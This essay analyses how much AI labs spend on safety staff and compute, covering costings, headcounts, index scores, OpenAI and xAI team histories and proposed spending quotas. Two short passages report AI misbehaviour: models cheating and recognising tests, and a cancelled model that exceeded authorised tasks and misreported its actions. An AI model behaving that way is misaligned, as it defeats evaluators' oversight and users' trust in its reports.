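People still have to check whether a result means what it seems to. In one popular benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline customer-service tasks. An automated pipeline would report that score as valid. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them, which makes human checks of the transcripts more important as the tests become automated.

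If AI tools halved the work of the core team and the reviewers, the 30-person lab would save about $1.8 million. Its full programme would still take 49 percent of its budget, because most of the programme's money goes to security staff. AI may eventually do much of the security work too, but attackers can use the same tools.

### The smallest team for a lab near the frontier

Based on these figures, a lab needs at least about 12 people for testing, filters and monitoring: a core team of nine, two reviewers and one person's time for an uplift trial. Security at level 3 adds 24, for a total of 36. Together with test runs and outside help, these staff would cost about $14 million a year. To keep that below 5 percent of its annual budget, a lab would need a budget of roughly $280 million, unless it could buy some of the work jointly with others.

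The true minimum could be far from 36. Eight people might be enough if AI tools halved the work of the 12 and the lab hired an outside firm for level 2 security, alongside two specialists of its own. If the model were dangerous enough to attract state hackers, the lab would need about 100 security staff. If the classifier paper's 29 authors had also all worked on filters full-time, the total would be near 140.

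The choice of security level matters most, and it is also where experts disagree most. RAND's specialists largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and differed over the details of level 3. Above level 3, they disagreed about basic questions. Some believed that level 3 measures could stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

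## How many people and how much money labs give to safety

Few labs say how many people work on safety, and the published figures cover different jobs. The best-known estimate, from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), is that about one in 30 employees at four leading labs does safety work. Olson called the estimate rough and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error.

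According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of Olson's column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Mentat adds that Olson doesn't disclose the counting method or define a safety role in the column. The total could include alignment researchers, policy staff and people who remove abusive content, or only some of these groups.

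The labs behind this average differ widely. Mentat gives reported figures of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year, so OpenAI probably had a little over 4,000 employees in March. On those numbers, just under 5 percent of OpenAI's staff worked on safety, compared with about 2.5 percent at the other three labs combined. That is odd, because Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety. Google DeepMind may lower the combined share, or Olson may have missed people at Anthropic.

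Even if Olson missed half of the safety staff, the four labs' share would still be under 7 percent. That share could also fall quickly. If OpenAI reached 8,000 employees without hiring anyone for safety, its share would drop to 2.5 percent, and it would need almost 200 more safety staff to keep its share unchanged.

OpenAI's figure matches the one that Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member, gave when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. The safety groups Kolter listed don't obviously include the people who protect the weights from thieves. The budget above for a lab of 5,000 people had 109 on the core team and alignment research, and 400 on security and the review of flagged conversations. OpenAI's 200 compares well with the 109, but it doesn't show how many people OpenAI has on security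 and review.

### What labs told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, surveys the labs it grades in its AI Safety Index. In 2026 it asked each lab to describe any team that works mainly on technical safety research, such as alignment tests or interpretability, and to estimate the team's technical staff in full-time equivalents. Labs had to count each person once and separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

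Z.ai, the Chinese lab formerly called Zhipu AI, was the only lab in the survey to give a staff number. It reported ten or more technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on filters and on preventing users from getting round the model's rules. This is product safety work, so no lab gave a staff number for longer-term research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders, Anthropic named four teams and Meta named two, all without staff numbers. The published table shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind.

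The duties that Z.ai reported elsewhere in the survey would stretch a centre of ten people. The company said it had a round-the-clock duty roster, a named incident commander and a tested way to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had held a live emergency drill in the past year. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees, so the roster would occupy at least half the centre unless other departments shared it.

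Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In July 2025, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu responded, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in the institute's December 2025 edition. In 2026, Meta responded for the first time and xAI stopped responding.

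Team names don't reliably show whether a lab is doing more or less safety work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to rebuild the safety team capacity it had lost. Ten months later, Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, two teams that OpenAI had dissolved. Without staff numbers from before and after, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the capacity came back.

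The answers do help show what share of labs have a safety team at all. Five of the nine labs in the index seem to have one: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's safety work as split between the team behind the Qwen models and the company's security team, an arrangement that may or may not count as having a safety team. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. That fits the report of two or three people, although xAI's silence in 2026 also left the institute with less evidence. It is unclear whether DeepSeek and Mistral have safety teams.

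### Index scores and the size of the lab

The index allows a rough comparison between a lab's size and its safety practices. Seven reviewers graded the labs in 2026 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 4.3 (best). The staff figures below come from Kolter, Mentat and the 2026 survey.

| Lab | Safety staff | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Teams named, no number | 2.67 | 2.66 |
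| OpenAI | About 200, all safety groups | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No number given | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Teams named, no number | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 10 or more, product safety | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No survey answer | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2 or 3, role not defined | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No survey answer | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No survey answer | Not graded | 0.33 |

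Size explains part of the pattern. The top three labs all spend heavily, and the three with the smallest resources, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, score below 1. But Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI have giant companies behind them, and none comes close to the top three. Meta's score is half of Anthropic's. Z.ai scores higher than xAI and about the same as Alibaba Cloud, though its compute budget is a small fraction of Anthropic's. A large budget may be necessary for a good score, but it clearly isn't enough.

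The institute attributes the three Chinese labs' ratings largely to China's rules rather than to the labs' own safety leadership. But DeepSeek operates under the same rules as Z.ai and scores about half as much, so the labs' own choices must also affect their scores.

The index also grades what labs do and disclose, and none of its 37 indicators covers a lab's safety budget. Ten of them concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the lab took part in the survey. The four labs that didn't answer in 2026 have the four lowest scores. Meta's score rose in the year it began to answer, and xAI's fell by almost half when it stopped. The reviewers also marked xAI down for other reasons, including that it had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. Still, a small lab that did careful work and published nothing about it would score badly.

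Score changes of a few hundredths aren't meaningful, because the institute added two indicators between the two editions and the panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven. DeepSeek's fall from 1.02 to 0.47 is harder to dismiss, though part of it may come from the new reviewers and indicators.

Some smaller companies disclose more than the largest labs do. In a separate 2025 comparison of AI companies' transparency, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 points out of 100, while the group that included Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged 36. IBM, which scored highest with 95, is not small, but Writer and AI21 Labs are tiny next to Google or Amazon, so a small budget evidently doesn't prevent a company from explaining what it does. Being open about a model costs much less than protecting it, and is weak evidence of how many people test it for weapons risks.

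### Estimates of spending

At $350,000 a person, the rate IFP used for government testers, the 373 people Olson counted across all four labs would cost roughly $130 million a year in wages. At twice that rate, they would cost about $260 million.

These sums are small for the companies involved. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, about a thousand times the lower estimate of all four labs' safety wages. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and it had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute.

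Compute for safety research may cost a large lab more than the researchers do. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. If the same share applied to the $4.1 billion it spent on training models in 2025, safety would have received about $250 million of compute. One hundred safety staff at $700,000 each would cost $70 million. The 6 percent may be unrepresentative, and training costs are only a stand-in for research compute, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. But it suggests that counting staff leaves out much of what a rich lab gives to safety. The omission is smaller for a small lab because it has little compute to give.

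Company filings are a good source of better numbers because investors can sue over false ones. US accounting rules require a company to report its research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will elect most of the board. These arrangements affect who could insist on safety spending, but they don't set an amount.

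Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's share prospectus closely, thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Of the measures it has proposed for the industry, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other labs didn't, but would slow development only if other labs did too. Mowshowitz's ten main points cover the company's cash, cash flow and compute commitments, but include no amount for safety. A company trying to attract investors has reasons to sound cheaper to run than it is, so the prospectus's tone is weak evidence about actual budgets.

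OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute include some funding figures, but most of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company. The foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". AI resilience covers independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus, but OpenAI's answer doesn't divide the money between the two areas. It would therefore be a mistake to count the whole $25 billion as safety spending, or to treat it as the lab's own budget.

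OpenAI has a much smaller programme that pays outsiders to study AI and mental health. It reported receiving more than 1,000 applications for $2 million in grants. Split equally, the money would come to less than $2,000 per application.

### Publications and job adverts

Labs rarely publish budgets, so researchers have tried to infer their priorities from what they do publish. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded each safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a trend for each lab.

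The share of safety publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke said the measurement was accurate but its connection to what one wants to know was dubious. For instance, the share at Anthropic might have fallen only because the company's product side had begun to publish more.

Readers pointed out a more basic problem, which is that Finke's program had not searched the separate alignment site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look low. The three collections also differ in kind. Finke's method gives a paper in an index the same weight as a post on a lab's front page, though the paper needs less of the lab's attention.

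Secrecy distorts publication shares even more. Labs rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but they publish safety results more freely. Suppose that 5 percent of a lab's research is about safety, and that it publishes all of this and a tenth of everything else. Safety would then make up 34 percent of its publications. If the lab began to publish a fifth of everything else, that share would drop to 21 percent, even though the lab was doing just as much safety research.

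Job adverts at least show what work a company wants to hire for. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles open at leading labs in early March 2026. Research of every kind made up 12 percent of the roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 percent at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent.

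Denain and Hutcheson don't give a separate share for safety, but their figures allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total, with around 50 for research and 200 for sales. So OpenAI was advertising about as many sales jobs as it had safety staff. If half of the research jobs were in safety, which is a generous guess, those safety jobs would be 3.5 percent of the listings. Some other safety jobs, such as guarding the weights or investigating misuse, would probably fall outside the research category.

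Job adverts are also an imperfect measure of safety staffing. One listing can lead to ten hires or to none, and a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Counting adverts would make a lab that had just finished hiring its safety team appear to have no interest in safety.

### The field outside the labs

About 620 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety at 68 active organisations in September 2025, according to a public count of the whole field. About 490 more worked on policy, governance and campaigning. The estimate for 2022 was about 400 people across both kinds of work. Technical staff had grown by around 21 percent a year, which is fast for a research field but far slower than the growth OpenAI planned for its own workforce in 2026.

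The count put 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. OpenAI's 15 and Kolter's 200 are only eight months apart, so most of the gap must come from the definition. The lower figure covers people who appeared, based partly on the labs' published research, to work full-time on technical safety research. In a company of 4,000, 15 people are 0.4 percent of staff and 200 are 5 percent. Anyone who compares labs' safety shares without checking the definitions could be wrong by a factor of 13.

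On this narrow definition, the four labs employed only about 15 percent of the people doing technical safety work. The UK AI Security Institute had 50, more than any of the four labs. If these figures are roughly right, the total amount of safety research depends less on the labs than Olson's column might suggest, and new labs without safety teams would not reduce it. Outside researchers can study published models and share methods with everyone, but they are a poor substitute for a lab's own testers because they can't test a model that the lab hasn't shown them.

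The count probably misses many people. It leaves out researchers who do safety work part-time, and academics and Chinese institutes that don't describe their work as AI safety. Other errors inflate the total. The count includes most of the staff of some organisations that do more than safety work, and it lists Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with 40.

### Labs that nobody has counted

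Almost all of these figures cover large or famous labs, but the worry about cheap hardware is mainly about new and small ones. Olson's count and the index both leave out the well-funded newcomers Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI. They also leave out MiniMax, Moonshot and Arcee, the 30-person company that trained its own large model. Finke says acquaintances believe Thinking Machines devotes about as much to making AI go well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, but didn't include the company in the analysis.

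Safe Superintelligence shows why the counts would be hard to extend. The company's stated purpose is only to build a safe superintelligence. If building that system counts as safety work, almost all of its staff are safety staff, but if only testing, safeguards and alignment research count, the share could be any size. The same problem arises on a smaller scale at a start-up whose founders do a little of everything.

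The share of labs that have a safety team is very uncertain because data are lacking. Suppose that only five of the nine labs in the index, the ones named earlier, have a team, and that there are 20 labs outside the index. The share could then be anywhere from 5 of 29 (17 percent), if none of those 20 has a team, to 25 of 29 (86 percent), if all of them do. Asking each lab who leads its safety work and how many people report to that person would narrow the range with very little effort.

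## Whether lack of money keeps safety teams small

A lab may have a small safety team because it can't pay for a bigger one, or because it has the money and spends it on something else. A single staff count fits either explanation, so what the lab does when it gets richer is more useful evidence.

If lack of money keeps safety teams small, a lab that couldn't afford one should set one up soon after a large funding round, and existing teams should get most of the chips and people they ask for when the lab is well funded. Safety's share of the budget may still fall, because much of the cost of safety work is fixed, so absolute spending is a better measure than share. If the lab's priorities keep safety teams small, new money will go mostly into training and products. Safety teams may then close even in the lab's best-funded years, and may grow after a scandal or a new law rather than after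 a funding round.

In this section, "lack of money" means that a lab could not pay for a basic safety programme, like the one costed above at $14 million a year, even if it put safety first. The definition is narrow because even a very rich lab can feel short of money, and another billion dollars would not change that, since it can always use more chips to keep up with its rivals.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

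OpenAI's record is a good test because the company once promised a specific amount of computing power. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

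Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team's compute budget never came close to 20 percent, according to six people familiar with the team who spoke anonymously. They said that OpenAI reviews the budget every quarter and that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

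The pledge was so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure would fit the third reading, which left 14 to 17 percent for the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team in its first year.

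The promise also covered only compute "secured to date" in July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept it while giving safety a smaller and smaller share as its total compute grew. At an invented growth rate of tripling every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would have been about 7 percent of the total after one year and under 1 percent after three.

Altman said in 2024 that the 20 percent was for safety work across the whole company. The announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the first paragraph ties the compute to the new team, and the announcement separates that team's task from the existing work on products such as ChatGPT. If Altman's account is right, chips used to test ChatGPT's filters would count towards the 20 percent, even though OpenAI made the promise as part of its work on superintelligence.

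Lack of money is a poor explanation for the team's trouble getting compute. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI six months before the pledge. Chips were scarce in 2023 even for companies that could pay, but the pledge covered chips OpenAI had already secured. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman and Altman then returned. Sources also said only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Either way, the company's leaders had chips and chose to use them elsewhere.

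### The teams that came after

OpenAI's later reorganisations are harder to interpret, because the company mostly reassigned people rather than dismissing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of future, more general AI had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo, by then a critic of the company, said that people had individually given up as it turned towards products. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record.

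OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI confirmed that the team's members had moved to other roles, while its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). According to Dataconomy, OpenAI set up the team partly to explain its goals to the public and its staff, although the team was also meant to help keep advanced AI obedient to human intentions in high-stakes situations. If most of the team's work was communication, closing it would have had little effect on testing, despite its name.

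In July 2026 Achiam resigned. Within days, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. It was the second time in less than two years that safety teams had come under a research leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and the head of ethics also left that summer.

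The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

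The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether those people are still a team. If a team needs its own lead, OpenAI as a whole has a safety team under Jain, but it isn't clear that Preparedness still counts as one. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, now studies self-improving AI. Aleksander Madry also left the post, in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave it up within a year.

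Nobody appears to have lost a job in the July change, so it can't have saved much money. By then, OpenAI's revenue had passed an annual rate of $40 billion. The company described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". These reasons concern focus and the company's appeal to investors.

Still, OpenAI continues to fund safety work. It had about 200 people across its safety groups by May 2026, probably more than in 2023, though no comparable count exists for that year. In 2024 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would focus much more on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. The closures fit that plan. As OpenAI got richer, it seems to have paid for the safety work it needs to release its next product and lost interest in separate teams that worked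 on more distant problems.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within three years it was rich. In January 2026, Tesla alone invested $2 billion in it at a valuation of roughly $230 billion (Electrek, 2026). This history makes xAI a closer parallel than OpenAI to the new labs that cheap hardware might bring in.

For most of 2025, however, xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people, according to two people familiar with the company. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, who report this in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, say that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Ten more people at $350,000 each would have cost $3.5 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Tesla's investment.

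Norman Mu, who led the small team, credited it with xAI's first risk management framework, first model cards (public descriptions of a model and its tests) and first rounds of safety training. But in December 2025, Mu and two other senior people responsible for safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, followed in February. Safety staff at X, Musk's social network, had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

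Former employees have blamed Musk's views rather than the budget. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* reports that one called safety a "dead org" at xAI and another said Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. Another former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). People who leave a company on bad terms may exaggerate, but the small team and the departures fit what they say. Musk replied that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026).

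xAI began a push to hire safety staff in early 2026. It did so after its model Grok had produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, and regulators in California, Britain and the European Union had opened investigations. The company had been able to afford these people for at least a year.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since reported some improvement. It says Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of how well models block malicious requests in biology and hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). If the results are accurate, a lab with a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index can build good filters. The tests don't measure how well the lab protects its weights or whether it would cancel a model's launch.

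### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to put Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, and the model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain said Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One tested whether the model stayed within the tasks people had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully.

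This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff have some power. The company was preparing to sell shares, so it had a strong reason to show investors a new product. It had also slowed another model in August, after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold.

But paying customers would notice these faults. A company that gives Codex access to its systems doesn't want a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's commercial interest was therefore fairly close to the public's, as is usual in product safety. The cost was also limited, because OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. A harder test would be a model that customers like but that endangers only other people.

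Labs have been less willing to commit to such decisions in advance. Axios reported that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. All four could easily afford a safety team, but they can't buy an assurance that their rivals would pause too, so competition is a better explanation than lack of money.

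### A separate unit or safety staff in every team

Musk's slogan and OpenAI's reorganisation both rest on an argument worth considering. People who build a model know it best and can fix faults early, whereas a separate unit may see it only shortly before launch. The Next Web points out that a central risk office can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger on these grounds. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

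The reply is that a separate safety unit can object. An engineer on a product team who finds a problem the week before launch has to take it to a manager whose job is to launch. A safety lead who has a different manager, and whose reputation depends on catching such problems, has less to lose by speaking up. A separate unit also makes it easier for regulators and the board to know whom to ask. If five product teams each accept a small risk, a central unit is more likely to notice the combined risk.

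Superalignment shows that separation isn't enough to secure resources. It had its own leaders, its own staff and a public promise of resources, but it still couldn't get chips after losing its ally in the company's leadership. GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that separation may not be necessary, since OpenAI stopped that launch after merging safety with research, though Jain still led safety for the whole company. Safety work at xAI in 2025 was far less centralised, and even colleagues at X couldn't find the right person to warn.

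Some broader evidence comes from banking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score covered, for example, whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may simply be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the study can't prove that the officers made the difference. But it measured the risk officer's standing in the company, which is more useful to know than the number of risk staff.

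A 40-person lab can hardly avoid spreading safety work across its staff. It could still give one person the right to delay a launch and take the matter to the board. This costs almost nothing, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why a small lab would fail to do it.

### What high pay does to smaller labs

Money matters more when a lab tries to hire. Many of the few hundred people who do technical safety work could instead work on making models more capable, so labs have to match the pay for capability research, which rises with the money to be made from AI. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised its head of Preparedness job at $555,000 a year plus shares. That salary is 2.8 percent of the budget of a lab with $20 million, but about 0.01 percent of the budget of a lab with $5 billion.

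OpenAI filled the post by hiring Scandinaro from Anthropic. The number of people in the field didn't change, although the move may have put a good person where the need was greater.

A simple model shows how one lab's generosity becomes another's shortage. Suppose the number of qualified people N rises with pay w as

N ∝ w^ε

where ε, the elasticity of supply, measures how strongly people respond to pay. Total spending on them is then proportional to w^(1 + ε). If the industry doubles that spending, pay rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1 + ε)) and the number of people by a factor of 2^(ε/(1 + ε)).

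| Elasticity ε | Rise in pay | Rise in safety staff | What a lab with a fixed budget can hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody new enters the field) | 100% | 0% | 50% fewer |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 37% fewer |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 21% fewer |

If the elasticity of the supply of safety staff is 0.5, a small lab that could once afford eight of them can now afford five, though the industry has 26 percent more. Nobody has measured the elasticity for this field. It is probably low over a few months and higher over several years, as people retrain, so small labs should be able to afford the fewest safety staff just after large labs start hiring.

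If a government gave every small lab a grant to hire safety staff at the same time, some of the money would go to higher salaries for people who already do safety work.

However, pay isn't the only thing that matters to safety researchers. Kokotajlo's colleagues left one of the best-funded labs in the world, and xAI lost its safety leaders despite its money. A small lab can offer a researcher direct access to the founder and a real say over releases, which might make up for a lower salary, but only if the founder takes responsibility for safety.

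### Evidence from airlines and workplaces

No one has given randomly chosen AI labs more money to see whether they hire safety staff. Economists have come closer to such an experiment in older industries, where accidents are frequent enough to measure.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, and the link was stronger for smaller carriers. Rose compared safety with earlier profits, so it is less likely that crashes caused the low profits. But bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the study does not prove that more money would have made the airlines safer.

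*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) came closer to proof. It compared injury records from individual American workplaces in the 2000s with changes in companies' cash that had little to do with how they ran those workplaces. One such change came from a 2004 law that let companies bring foreign profits home for a year at a tax rate of about 5 percent, instead of up to 35 percent. Injury rates fell after such windfalls, and rose with debt and after cash shortfalls. So at least some companies would have spent more on safety if they had had the money.

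Later work found that companies with enough money also cut corners on safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, compared companies that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts, against one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12 percent. Managers close to a target seem to have pushed workers harder or put off safety spending to reach it. The study was not an experiment, but the difference is hard to explain by lack of money, since companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries.

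In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell substantially after investment firms took publicly traded companies private, and stayed lower. Buyouts usually add a lot of debt to a company, which on the earlier evidence should have made injuries more common. Relief from the pressure to report good short-term profits may have outweighed the effect of the debt. Buyouts of companies that were already private had no such effect on injuries. The finding is relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic because they are moving towards the stock market.

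Some of this applies to AI labs. A lab can postpone a red-teaming exercise as easily as an airline can postpone maintenance, and either delay saves money immediately, while any harm comes later. Rose's result for smaller carriers is also consistent with safety work having large fixed costs.

AI labs differ from airlines and factories in other ways. An injured worker costs an employer money through insurance and lost output, and an airline loses passengers after a crash. The victims of a misused model mostly neither work for the lab nor buy from it, so the lab has less reason to spend a windfall on protecting them. Airlines and factories also operate under detailed safety rules and know what to buy with extra money, whereas labs can't yet buy a reliable method for aligning very capable models. Finally, AI labs can make heavy losses and still have plenty of cash from investors, so low profits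 don't reliably show that a lab is short of money.

The airline and tax-windfall results are therefore most relevant to a lab like the 30-person one costed earlier, which would have to spend 56 percent of its budget on a full programme. More money, or cheaper safety work, could change what such a lab does. The study of profit forecasts is a better guide to labs that could pay for the programme many times over. A growing start-up will eventually become one of these richer labs, and xAI still had a safety team of two or three people when it did.

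## Proposals to reserve a fixed share for safety

If rich labs choose to spend little on safety, a government could require them to set aside a fixed share of their money or compute. Researchers have suggested several figures, which are hard to compare because they are shares of different things: a company's research budget, a lab's total compute, or a country's income.

### A third of research budgets

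The best-known proposed share is at least one-third. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend that share of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

Bengio and his co-authors argued that developers lack good ways to check whether a capable model would use its dangerous abilities, and that society lacks good defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. Without progress on these problems, a developer must either risk building something unsafe or fall behind rivals who accept more risk. They also warned that research might not solve the problems in time, however much money it gets.

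This argument supports spending much more on safety, but not specifically a third. The paper calls a third comparable to the companies' funding for capabilities, but a company that put the other two-thirds into capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. For comparison, Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. In the same week, research carried out by AI itself took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

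### A quarter of all compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a stricter rule. Leading American labs would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Safety would therefore get at least five-sixths of research compute. A lab could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits.

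The AI Futures Project's proposal is mainly meant to slow the labs down while letting them earn money. The group wants strict limits in place by the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering. It would first reserve a minimum share of about 5 percent for safety, which is low enough that little would go wrong if labs misused all of it, and raise the minimum once the rules seemed to work. It recommends that the government and the labs try out a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now.

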